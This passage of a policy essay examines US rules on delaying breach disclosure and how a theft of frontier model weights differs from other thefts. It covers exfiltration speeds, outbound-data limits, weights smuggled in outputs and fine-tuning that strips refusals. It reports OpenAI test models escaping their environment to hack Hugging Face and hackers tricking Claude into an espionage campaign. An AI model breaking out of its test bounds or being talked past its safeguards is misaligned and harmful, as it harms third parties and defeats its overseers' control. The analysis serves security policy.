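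Both the rule and the guidelines appear to have still been in place at the start of December 2026. In April, five banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 (SIFMA, *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026), and the SEC's chairman was already reviewing the agency's disclosure rules. But Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still lists the four-day filing among companies' duties. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (23 November 2026) described some of the SEC's most significant reforms as proposals, with final rules expected in early 2027.

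The evidence on the guidelines is a little weaker because the Justice Department has archived the post that announced them, *Justice Department Issues Guidelines in Response to National Security and Public Safety*, with a general warning that archived pages may be outdated. But no replacement seems to have appeared, and in April SIFMA described the same exception as current, citing an FBI directive from February 2025.

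### When the announcement is the danger

Under the guidelines, whether a company may stay silent depends mainly on whether disclosure would be dangerous, not on whether the incident is. If a power station's owner has already evicted an intruder who could have shut it down, announcing the break-in may create no further risk, even though the incident was dangerous. The department says disclosure threatens the public less often than incidents do, and that prompt disclosure often benefits investors, public safety and national security overall. It expects that most companies can describe an incident in general terms without doing harm.

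The guidelines then list the circumstances in which the department expects disclosure to be too dangerous. Most match a reason investigators have given for silence in earlier cases.

A company can ask for a delay if the intruder probably used a method with no well-known defence, such as exploiting a flaw that has no patch, and the announcement could lead to more attacks, like the second surge against Exchange. But a company doesn't have to name the flaw in its filing, so this ground should apply only when even a general description would help attackers find it. The reason for delay also disappears once defenders have a patch.

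Another ground covers systems that hold sensitive government information, including research under a government contract. It applies only if the announcement would make the information or the system vulnerable to *further* exploitation. This protects files still in the network from a second intruder, for example, but it fits poorly when somebody has already copied the files.

The ground for repairs reflects the concern about tipping off intruders. A company can seek a delay if it is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system and revealing that it knows about the incident would undermine the repairs. Miskanic gave much the same reason for the Postal Service's delay. But a company that wants a few weeks of silence to map an intruder's footholds may not qualify, because its systems may not be critical.

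Government agencies can recommend a delay for the same kind of repairs, and they have two further grounds that a company might know nothing about. The first is the risk that the announcement would reveal a confidential source, national security information or sensitive police information. The department considers this risk higher when the company learned of the intrusion only from the government. If the Dutch had warned an American company about Cozy Bear, for example, a prompt announcement might have led the Russians to ask how the company knew.

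The other is a planned operation, such as seizing servers or arresting a suspect. The government must be ready to carry it out, or know that someone else is, and the announcement must pose a "demonstrable threat or impediment" to its success. This test is stricter than requiring only an open investigation. The FBI could probably have met it before the Snake takedown.

The list doesn't include watching an intruder only to learn more about it. A counterintelligence officer who wanted to do that would probably have to rely on the protection of national security information, which is vague enough to cover a lot. An agency could also propose a type of case that isn't listed, because the guidelines describe the listed ones only as those the department anticipates.

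The department can also approve partial silence, for example by letting a company withhold what the intruder did while requiring it to announce when the incident happened. APT1's reaction to Mandiant's report suggests that withholding details can help, though less so while the intruder is still in the network.

### Thirty days, thirty more, then sixty

The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date the filing was due, and the Attorney General can add up to 30 more if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days. Under the SEC's rule, this final period requires a substantial risk to national security, and a risk to public safety justifies only the earlier delays. One passage of the guidelines also mentions public safety for the final period, but the guidelines do not have the force of law.

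Suppose the appointment-software company is listed and decides on Monday, 4 January 2027, that its intrusion is material:

| Stage | Latest date for the announcement |
|---|---|
| No delay | 8 January |
| First delay, up to 30 days | 7 February |
| Second delay, up to 30 days | 9 March |
| Final delay, up to 60 days | 8 May |
| Beyond 120 days | Only if the SEC grants an exemption |

These periods are maximums. The department can set a shorter one or end a delay early if the danger passes. Anyone who wants the second period should ask at least five business days before the first one ends and explain why the risk continues. Beyond 120 days, the Attorney General can only say that more time is necessary, and the SEC decides whether to allow it. So even the official procedure has a default end date, although 120 days is a long time in the commercial life of a frontier model.

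An agency that wants silence must also find out whether the company would agree to a delay before asking the department for one. Under the rule, the company "may delay" its filing, so it can decline and announce the breach on time.

The exception only postpones the public filing. Under the exception, the company can still remove the intruder and phone the forty hospitals. A separate SEC rule, Regulation FD, restricts companies from giving important news to selected investors, but it doesn't restrict a confidential warning to a customer that needs to change its passwords.

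People whose personal data was stolen may have less protection against a long silence than investors do. Most state data-breach laws, which cover notice to those people, let the police request a delay. SIFMA says the SEC's exception is much narrower than these state provisions. A narrower exception is better for someone who hasn't yet been told that their Social Security number was stolen, though the trade groups consider it a fault in the SEC's rule.

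SIFMA also complains that four business days is too short for a company and several agencies to assess the danger, especially when a government shutdown leaves the agencies short-staffed. But the guidelines encourage companies to contact the FBI well before they decide whether an incident is material. AT&T did so in 2024.

### AT&T's 84 days

AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that somebody had stolen records of its customers' calls and texts. The company kept the records with Snowflake, a data storage and analysis firm. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), a username and password were enough to open the database. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the thieves had access from 14 to 25 April, so they kept it for six days after AT&T found out. Neither account suggests that AT&T left the database open on purpose.

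The records covered nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers, roughly 110 million people, over six months of 2022 and one day in January 2023. They showed which numbers had been in contact, how often, and the total call time per day or month. Some also identified nearby cell towers, which gives a rough location. They did not include names or the content of messages, but AT&T acknowledged that people can often find the name behind a phone number online.

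AT&T reported the theft to the FBI soon after identifying it, before deciding whether it was material. AT&T (2024) said in its filing that the Justice Department had approved delays in disclosure on 9 May and 5 June. The company made the theft public on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it and 64 days after the first approval. It had apparently used all or nearly all of the 60 days that the first two delay periods allow. By then, AT&T understood that the authorities had caught at least one person.

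The FBI told KrebsOnSecurity that the parties had discussed a delay because of possible risks to national security or public safety, and that AT&T had meanwhile shared information that helped the investigation. It didn't say which grounds applied. The arrest suggests that one reason was a planned operation, but there may have been others, since call records can also reveal an official's contacts.

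Silence can't have helped AT&T evict the thieves unnoticed, because the thieves' access had ended two weeks before the first delay was approved. In June Mandiant published a report on the wider campaign against Snowflake's customers, so from then on the hackers had good reason to think investigators were after them. News about AT&T in particular might still have put an arrest at risk, but the argument for the second delay was probably weaker than for the first.

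Customers could do nothing about calls they had already made, but some could still have used a warning. An example is someone hiding from a violent former partner, if the call records of the person in hiding showed a new number and a nearby cell tower.

Four days after the announcement, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked AT&T why it had delayed and when it had told the police. Their letter, published by Blumenthal's office (2024), attributed the theft to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that had already offered other Snowflake customers' data for sale. The senators feared that foreign intelligence agencies might obtain AT&T's records. On 2 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked the Attorney General to explain the Justice Department's part in the delay.

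The hackers were criminals, so the case provides little evidence about whether silence helps against a state intruder. But it shows that the government will use the exception even when the victims include most of a telephone company's customers.

### Who can check that silence is necessary?

The Justice Department alone decides whether to allow the first 120 days of delay. It consults the FBI and other agencies, but the FBI may be running the investigation that the silence would protect, and many of the facts come from the company. The SEC receives written notice of a delay but cannot refuse it during this time. Nobody in the process represents the customers, and the guidelines expressly give no one any rights or remedies. By contrast, the FBI needed a judge's permission to delay telling the owners of computers infected with Snake.

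A company may have its own reasons to want a delay. The trade groups complain that early filings invite shareholder lawsuits. Erez Liebermann, a lawyer who represents companies in these cases, told American Banker that a filing can help a criminal gang in ransom negotiations by confirming that the attack was material. Both can harm the victim, but neither is a risk to national security or public safety.

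The department's power to refuse should stop a company that exaggerates the danger, and a company that wants to speak can refuse the government's request. These checks fail when both sides prefer silence. The FBI then keeps its investigation secret, the company postpones the lawsuits, and the people who would object don't know that anything is being withheld.

The department may have its own interest in delaying disclosure. Grassley asked whether its records were among those stolen from AT&T. If they were, the department was deciding when the public would hear about a breach that had exposed its own staff.

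Congress can question a delay afterwards, as the senators did, but it needs information to do so. AT&T disclosed when the Justice Department approved its two delays, but not why. The department could publish its grounds once a delay ended, except where a source still needed protection. Before the department decided, an official with no part in the investigation could also argue on behalf of the people waiting to be told.

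Outsiders disagree about how dangerous these filings are. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America, one of the groups seeking repeal, told American Banker that even a filing without details could lead AI-driven hacking systems to a weakened company. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, said it was "a stretch" to call the filing a roadmap for hackers, because it need not mention the flaw or the attacker's method.

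The rule also produces few filings. A law firm counted 29 companies that reported a material incident under Item 1.05 in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in 2024, and 50 that used a voluntary part of the form. Each company judges for itself whether an incident is material, so it can stay silent without asking for a delay if it concludes that investors wouldn't care.

### Which AI developers would have to report a theft?

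The SEC's rule applies to listed companies, including Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI was still private in early autumn, and private companies normally don't have to report incidents under the rule. Foreign companies with US listings, such as Alibaba, report material incidents on a different form.

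Even for a listed developer, the test is whether the theft would matter to investors. Stolen weights would probably be material to Anthropic, whose business depends on its models. Alphabet earns most of its money elsewhere and might more easily argue that a similar theft was immaterial, although the danger to the public could be just as great.

California's AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition includes the exfiltration of model weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a foreign state had copied its weights would therefore not have to report the theft under that definition until someone was hurt or killed. A developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers a critical safety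 incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its definitions, as amended in 2026, largely follow California's, so it probably has the same gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the theft itself. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for a first report to the European Commission's AI Office within five days. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

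All these reports go to officials, and the developer doesn't have to tell the public at the same time. None of the three rules has a procedure like the Attorney General's for postponing a report during an investigation. Investigators need one less when the report is confidential, but American counterintelligence officers might still object to a developer telling a regulator in Brussels within five days.

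The 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure may eventually fill part of the gap. It would require covered organizations to report a substantial loss of confidentiality to CISA within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors it applies to, so a large AI developer would probably have to report stolen weights. But the final rule has been postponed again. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reported that it was still under government review on 1 October and would probably take effect in early 2027. The Justice Department has said it will reassess its guidelines on delaying disclosure once that rule is complete.

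## What changes when the stolen thing is a frontier model?

Stolen emails, personnel files and passwords give a spy information, but a stolen frontier model can also write software, look for security flaws or plan an attack for whoever runs it. Removing the intruder from the developer's network doesn't stop the thief from using the copy, and that network may no longer be the most useful place for investigators to watch.

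### A copy nobody can recall

The victim of an ordinary theft can often make the stolen thing less useful. A company can change a stolen password, and an intelligence service can withdraw an agent whose name has leaked, although it loses the agent's reports.

A developer has no such remedy for copied weights, because the file works on its own. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* describes the same problem with models whose developers publish the weights. Nobody can recall the files, and the developer can no longer monitor or restrict how people use them. The main difference with a stolen copy is that only the thief has it at first.

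A stolen copy runs without the developer's request filters and account bans, which stay on the developer's own computers. The copy is still trained to refuse some requests, but a thief can remove those refusals with some further training. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal essay by Banerjee, lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses of a model altered this way.

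In ordinary espionage, the closest parallel to a stolen model is a stolen hacking tool. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights mentions EpMe, a flaw that Chinese hackers acquired from the NSA and used for at least four years before it was discovered. During that time, anyone with the flawed software was exposed. Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch that stops the tool from working on updated machines, but no patch can disable a stolen model.

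The developer still has the original, so it can run the model to look for the software flaws the thief is likely to find, then report them to the makers. It could do this without revealing the theft, since security researchers report flaws all the time. That would make the stolen copy less useful for hacking, though not for other purposes.

Once the thief has taken a copy of the model, investigators can learn little about how the thief is using it from watching the developer's network. They would need access to the thief's own systems, like the access the Dutch had in Moscow.

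### How fast the weights can leave

A frontier model is a large file, and RAND described such models in 2024 as reaching terabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, calls model weights uniquely defensible because of their size. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and moving them covertly is harder than moving a few documents.

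Copying out a terabyte is still not very hard over a fast connection. At 100 megabits a second, it takes about 22 hours. Newer models may be larger. The Beijing company Moonshot puts its Kimi K3 model at 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size would fill 5.6 terabytes.

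| Outbound speed available to the thief | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 5.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 52 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 1.4 years |

The appointment-software company planned to watch its intruder for two weeks. In that time, an intruder with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model fifteen times. Aldridge's four to eight weeks of preparation for an eviction would be far too long unless the developer first cut every path between the intruder and the weights.

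These times assume that the intruder uses the whole connection without anybody noticing. A careful thief would go more slowly to blend in with normal traffic. But a thief who can run programs where the weights are stored could first round them to fewer digits. This can shrink the file to half or a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

Interrupting a theft partway helps a model developer more than it helps the owner of personnel files. An intruder that has copied 60% of a set of personnel files has already harmed 60% of the people in them. A model with 40% of its weights missing probably won't work, so a developer that breaks the connection after 13 of the 22 hours may prevent nearly all of the harm. But after 20 hours, investigators have very little time left to collect more evidence safely, and a thief that still has another foothold can come back for the rest.

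### How outbound limits buy time

A developer can lengthen these times by limiting how much data can leave the place where it stores the weights. An intruder with administrator access might switch off a software limit, so RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry much data. RAND includes this measure in the fourth of its five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers.

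RAND suggests, as an example, limiting the total data that leaves a protected site each year to 5% of the size of the weights, though it calls for more research on the exact figure. At that rate, stealing a full copy from one site would take 20 years. But a developer may keep copies at several sites, each with its own limit. An intruder with access to 20 sites could take a different 5% of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year.

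The limit also restricts legitimate use. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 13,000 bits a second. If each *token*, the piece of a word that a model produces at each step, takes up four bytes, the site could send roughly 400 tokens a second. That is enough for perhaps ten people reading answers as the model writes them, which is too few for a popular chatbot.

To work within a tight limit on outgoing data, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests that a developer put the systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area with the weights and send out only the results. The developer can also remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The limit reduces the loss even if nobody detects the theft, so it is more dependable than a plan that relies on staff noticing an intruder in time.

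#### Weights hidden in answers

A model that serves customers has to send them answers, and an intruder who controls the serving software could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. RAND's third level therefore limits how much text one account can request, and RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens a second a full copy would probably take months. At that rate and four bytes a token, one account would need about 79 years to receive a terabyte, but a thousand accounts could do it in 29 days, so RAND's caution is reasonable.

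*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for this kind of smuggling, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

#### Isolated data centres

In 2024 RAND thought it was not yet feasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. RAND is more hopeful about a narrower case in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which argues that developers could build special facilities now with proven technology. These would have limited connectivity, fixed software, few people allowed inside, and hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the models that companies sell to the public would mostly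 remain outside.

A developer that had already limited outbound traffic could watch an intruder for longer. To be sure of protecting a one-terabyte model during a two-week watch, it would need to keep total outbound traffic below 6.6 megabits a second. For an eight-week watch, the limit would be 1.7. These limits would protect only the weights. Training techniques can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, and a few pages of notes could be sent in seconds even under the lower limit.

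### What the thief would need

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would have cost less than $5,000. Prices for today's largest models may differ, and the thief also needs suitable machines. A one-terabyte model would need thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. A state could easily obtain that many chips, and a wealthy criminal group could probably rent them.

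A shortage of chips makes stolen weights more attractive, because a company that uses them can skip training. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Those 16,000 chips might not be enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers, but even if each copy of a stolen model needed 100 chips, they could run 160 copies at once, which would be plenty for a spying operation.

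The thief also needs engineers who can make the model run across many chips. A country with its own AI companies has such engineers, but a criminal group might struggle for longer.

Using the model could also expose the theft. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights or sell public access to them, partly because of the diplomatic harm if the world learned where they came from. A developer could recognise its own model by training it to react to a secret phrase, then typing that phrase into the suspected copy. But this works only if the developer can send the copy a message, and an intelligence service that kept the model for its own staff wouldn't allow that. So the fear of exposure probably discourages a thief from sharing the model more than from using it privately.

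### What a stolen model could do

The clearest recent evidence of how well AI models can hack comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, with their usual safeguards removed, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack.

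A thief who stripped a stolen model of its safeguards would have something similar. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI set up the test and told the models to carry out tens of thousands of automated actions, while a thief would have to build its own system for directing the model. The estimate of two weeks also comes from anonymous sources. But the models did break into another company's systems, without anyone asking them to attack that company.

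Security specialists disagree about how much more a stolen American model would help hackers than the models they can already download. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its strongest models, partly because of the models' hacking ability. TechCentral's *US scored 'own goal' with ban on top Anthropic model* reports that more than 50 security leaders objected, arguing that other models, including China's Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities. One of them, Joshua Saxe, considered Anthropic's Mythos the best at finding security flaws but only an incremental advance on open models.

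The signatories wanted to keep using Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. A month later, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reported that even the newer Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. If that gap holds outside the benchmarks, a stolen American model would help hackers considerably more than a free Chinese one.

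Tests and accidents show what a model can do, but forecasting misuse also requires knowing whether anyone wants to misuse it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the disruption AI companies had predicted arrived in October in an unexpected form. Somebody had discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and some sites went offline to install the fix. This suggests that defenders may have to work much faster than before, but it isn't evidence that anybody has used stolen weights.

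It is harder to establish how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A written test can show that the model knows a procedure, but a person still has to obtain the materials and make the procedure work in a laboratory. Predicting that stolen weights would lead to a biological attack therefore requires more assumptions than predicting that the thief would use them for hacking.

#### Secret use and onward leaks

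A state that stole a model would probably first use it to speed up what its hackers already do, such as breaking into foreign ministries. It would have some reasons to hold back, because it would want to keep the theft secret and could face retaliation. A criminal group that obtained the weights would have fewer reasons to hold back.

The weights could reach criminals if someone inside the state's programme leaked them or another hacker stole them from the state. The state could also sell them, and each buyer would be another organisation that could leak them or have them stolen. Banerjee imagines other governments paying $100 million or more, though he doubts there is much of a market while open models are only a few months behind.

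RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. There was no sign of state theft in either case, but once the files were out, nobody could get them back.

A state's hackers could start using a stolen model within days, while a leak to criminals might take a year or never happen. In the first weeks after a theft, the main danger is therefore what the state itself will do with the model.

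### Four months of advantage and 120 days of silence

Stolen weights give an unusual advantage only until other people can get an equally good model. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months. The SEC's rule lets a listed company delay its announcement by up to 120 days, almost the same length of time. A developer that received every extension might announce the theft at about the time anyone could download a comparable model.

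Even a shorter delay would cover much of that period. AT&T stayed silent for 84 days, about two-thirds of four months. The developer may also discover the theft late. If it took 30 days to notice and then stayed silent for another 120, the public would learn of the theft about a month after the thief's advantage had supposedly run out.

The match between the two periods is a coincidence, though, and four months is only a rough guide to how long stolen weights keep their advantage, because the figure describes general ability. If Kimi K3 was well behind on cybersecurity in July, the advantage in hacking could last longer than the overall lag suggests.

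The lag also concerns models that developers have released. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer is still using privately, especially if it speeds up AI research. If a developer keeps a model private for three months before release, a thief who copies it on the first day could have seven months before an open model catches up.

The advantage might not last as long for the Chinese government. The security leaders who wrote to the Trump administration thought China probably had capabilities that weren't publicly known. Its unreleased models might already be nearly as capable as the stolen one, in which case it would gain less from the theft than a state with no AI industry.

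Chinese developers may also depend on the American companies they are trying to catch up with. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If American companies stopped that extraction, open models might fall further behind and stolen weights would keep their value for longer.

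The advantage also takes time to disappear. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, matching a stolen model from scratch would take about 70% of the original computing power after four months and an eighth after two years. The thief would keep whatever it had already gained with the model, such as footholds in other networks.

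In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain AI models permanently. Sytsma expects more to depend, in the long run, on controlling whatever people need to do harm with a model. On this view, a few months of warning would be valuable because software makers and hospitals could use the time to repair their systems. If the developer and the government keep the theft secret for those months, few of the people who need to prepare will know to hurry.

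### The argument for keeping quieter

An investigator could reply that stolen weights call for more secrecy than stolen files, because so much depends on what the thief does next. A thief that believes nobody has noticed may move the weights to its own data centre by a route that investigators can follow. It may also keep only one or two copies, but if it learns that it has been found, it can make ten more in an afternoon.

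Secrecy would matter most if investigators had a realistic chance of destroying the stolen copies. Suppose they had an 80% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others. They would destroy all of three copies 51% of the time, and all of ten only 11% of the time. So secrecy could help a great deal in the first days, before the thief had made backups. But the FBI needed a court order to disable Snake on American computers, and deleting a file in a Russian or Chinese government data centre would be a hostile act against another state. Investigators could also never be certain they had found every copy.

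Finding the weights would be useful even if nobody could delete them. Investigators who knew where the model was running might recognise attacks from there, or learn which part of the government was using it. As with the Dutch access to Cozy Bear, that would be a good reason to hide how they know where the model is, but a weaker reason to hide the theft itself.

Publicity might also make the thief less careful. A state that fears the diplomatic consequences of exposure has a reason to use the model sparingly, and a public accusation weakens that reason. But governments usually deny such accusations, as China did after Mandiant's report on APT1, and using the stolen model openly would make the denial hard to believe.

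Announcing the theft might also attract other thieves. They would learn that somebody got past the developer's defences, and that there is now a second copy, perhaps with worse protection. The weakness in the developer's defences is a serious concern until the developer fixes it, and mostly goes away after that. The second copy is harder to dismiss. The developer could reduce that risk by not naming the state it suspects, although experienced intelligence services would probably guess.

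However, keeping the theft quiet could give the same thief a second chance, at another developer. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance to steal a model, because AI companies would tighten their security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if the attacker got many. Companies that never hear of the theft have less reason to tighten their security.

#### Decoy weights

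The case for secrecy is stronger when the intruder is after a decoy. RAND suggests leaving a false copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, with an alarm that sounds if anyone opens the file. Most employees wouldn't know the copy existed. RAND admits that many experts consider such traps ineffective. An intruder who has read the staff's messages may also know where the real file is.

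But a decoy model could keep a thief connected for much longer than the memos at Berkeley, which held Stoll's intruder for little more than an hour. Copying a terabyte of meaningless numbers at 100 megabits a second would take most of a day, and the thief might not discover the trick until engineers tried to run the file. Staying quiet about the decoy would do outsiders very little harm, as long as the intruder couldn't reach the real weights in the meantime.

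### Has anybody stolen frontier weights?

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

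Khanna warned that theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply from the companies seems to have become public since.

In April, Senator Banks's office (2026) had already published letters asking nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the US government about security threats. According to Select Committee Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a hearing of Khanna's committee that the United States was in no position to safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them.

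Alper writes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, although companies have reported many cases of distillation. The closest recent breach was at Fireworks, which provides computing services for AI. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. There is no public sign that a state was involved or that the criminals obtained a frontier model.

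The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer might not have noticed one, and California's law doesn't require it to report stolen weights until somebody is hurt. It could also have told the FBI and agreed to keep quiet. Khanna's letters asked about attempts as well as thefts, so full answers would show how often somebody tries, even if no company has lost a model.

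## What have AI companies' breaches shown about speaking early or late?

OpenAI once kept a break-in from the public and the FBI for more than a year, although no investigator had asked it to. Since then, AI companies and US agencies have disclosed some cases of hacking or copying within days and others much later. No state is known to have copied frontier weights in any of these cases, so they are only indirect evidence about how to handle such a theft.

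### OpenAI's hacked forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that executives told the whole staff at a meeting that April and informed the board. The public learned of the breach only on 4 July 2024, from the *New York Times*.

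According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence about the breach. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and OpenAI believed the hacker was one person with no known link to a foreign government. It concluded there was no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

OpenAI had no police operation to protect, because the police did not know about the breach. It also made little effort to hide its discovery from the hacker. It had told every employee, and a hacker who could still read the staff's messages would probably have seen them discussing the breach.

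OpenAI had a fair argument for not alerting its customers, because they had no password to change. Its judgement about who the hacker worked for is harder to defend. Staff at Berkeley at first thought their own intruder was a student prankster. A company sees only what an intruder does on its own network, while the FBI may have seen the same person elsewhere.

The breach also worried some people inside OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that it prompted an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to write to the board. According to The Daily Beast, he warned the board about foreign adversaries. But only people inside the company could act on his warning. Other developers did not know that somebody was collecting technical details from a competitor's staff, so they had no particular reason to check their own forums.

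A thief who steals forum posts gets ideas and descriptions, which is much less than a working model. The posts can still help with a later theft, as the manuals stolen from the US personnel office might have. A developer could probably keep a similar breach quiet today without breaking California's AI law.

OpenAI's reasoning could also lead a company to keep quiet about stolen weights. Weights contain no customer records, and in the first weeks the company might well have no evidence linking the thief to a government. The company would find it much harder to argue that the theft posed no threat to national security, but it would still be making that judgement alone unless it called the FBI.

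### Ten days of mapping a state-backed group

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its model Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied involvement.

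The hackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the important steps. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking into a target's network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

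During the ten days Anthropic took to map the campaign, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and passed information to the authorities. Each ban could have alerted the group to the investigation, which is the usual objection to acting piecemeal.

Waiting would have given the hackers time to do much more harm, though. Even at four hours a time, an account left running for ten days could have worked through the sequence in Anthropic's example about 60 times. Anthropic also risked less by alerting the hackers than the appointment-software company did, because GTG-1002 was misusing a service it had signed up for and had no reported footholds in Anthropic's own network. A banned hacker could open another account but could not use a hidden program to restore the old one.

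The bans did not help organisations whose networks the hackers had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to those networks for longer operations, and those teams might not have needed Claude. The victims needed a warning so that they could remove the intruders.

Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about seven weeks after the ten days ended. By then it had notified the authorities, affected organisations and industry partners. The report does not explain the gap. The wait probably did little harm to the targets Anthropic had contacted, but companies it had not notified didn't yet know how the hackers worked, and somebody could have used the same approach against them with a different model.

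#### Why this would not work with copied weights

When customers use Claude through Anthropic's service, their requests pass through computers that Anthropic controls or can monitor. Anthropic can examine the requests, notice that several accounts are working together, and close those accounts. If a customer is attacking someone, the requests also contain clues to the target, which is presumably how Anthropic knew which organisations to notify.

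A thief running copied weights would send Anthropic no requests, so the company would have no accounts to ban and no list of targets to contact, like the 30 in the GTG-1002 case. Even in that case, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have missed any work the hackers did with another company's model.

This also limits partial notice. The appointment-software company can phone forty hospitals because it knows whose passwords the intruder took. After a theft of weights, a developer would usually have to guess from the model's abilities who was in danger. It could privately warn the makers of important software, for example, but would probably miss some of the organisations the thief was attacking.

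Unauthorised access to a restricted model is a closer parallel to model theft, but it can be easier to stop. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, described Anthropic's investigation of a report that outsiders had reached its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems, days after the model's limited release. If the report was right, Anthropic could have ended the outsiders' use of the model by closing that route, as long as they had no copy of the weights.

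### Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the breach before anyone had publicly identified the culprit. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the same week the company detected the intruder. By then Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to the police. It did not yet know which AI model had carried out the attack or whether the intruder had reached any customer's data.

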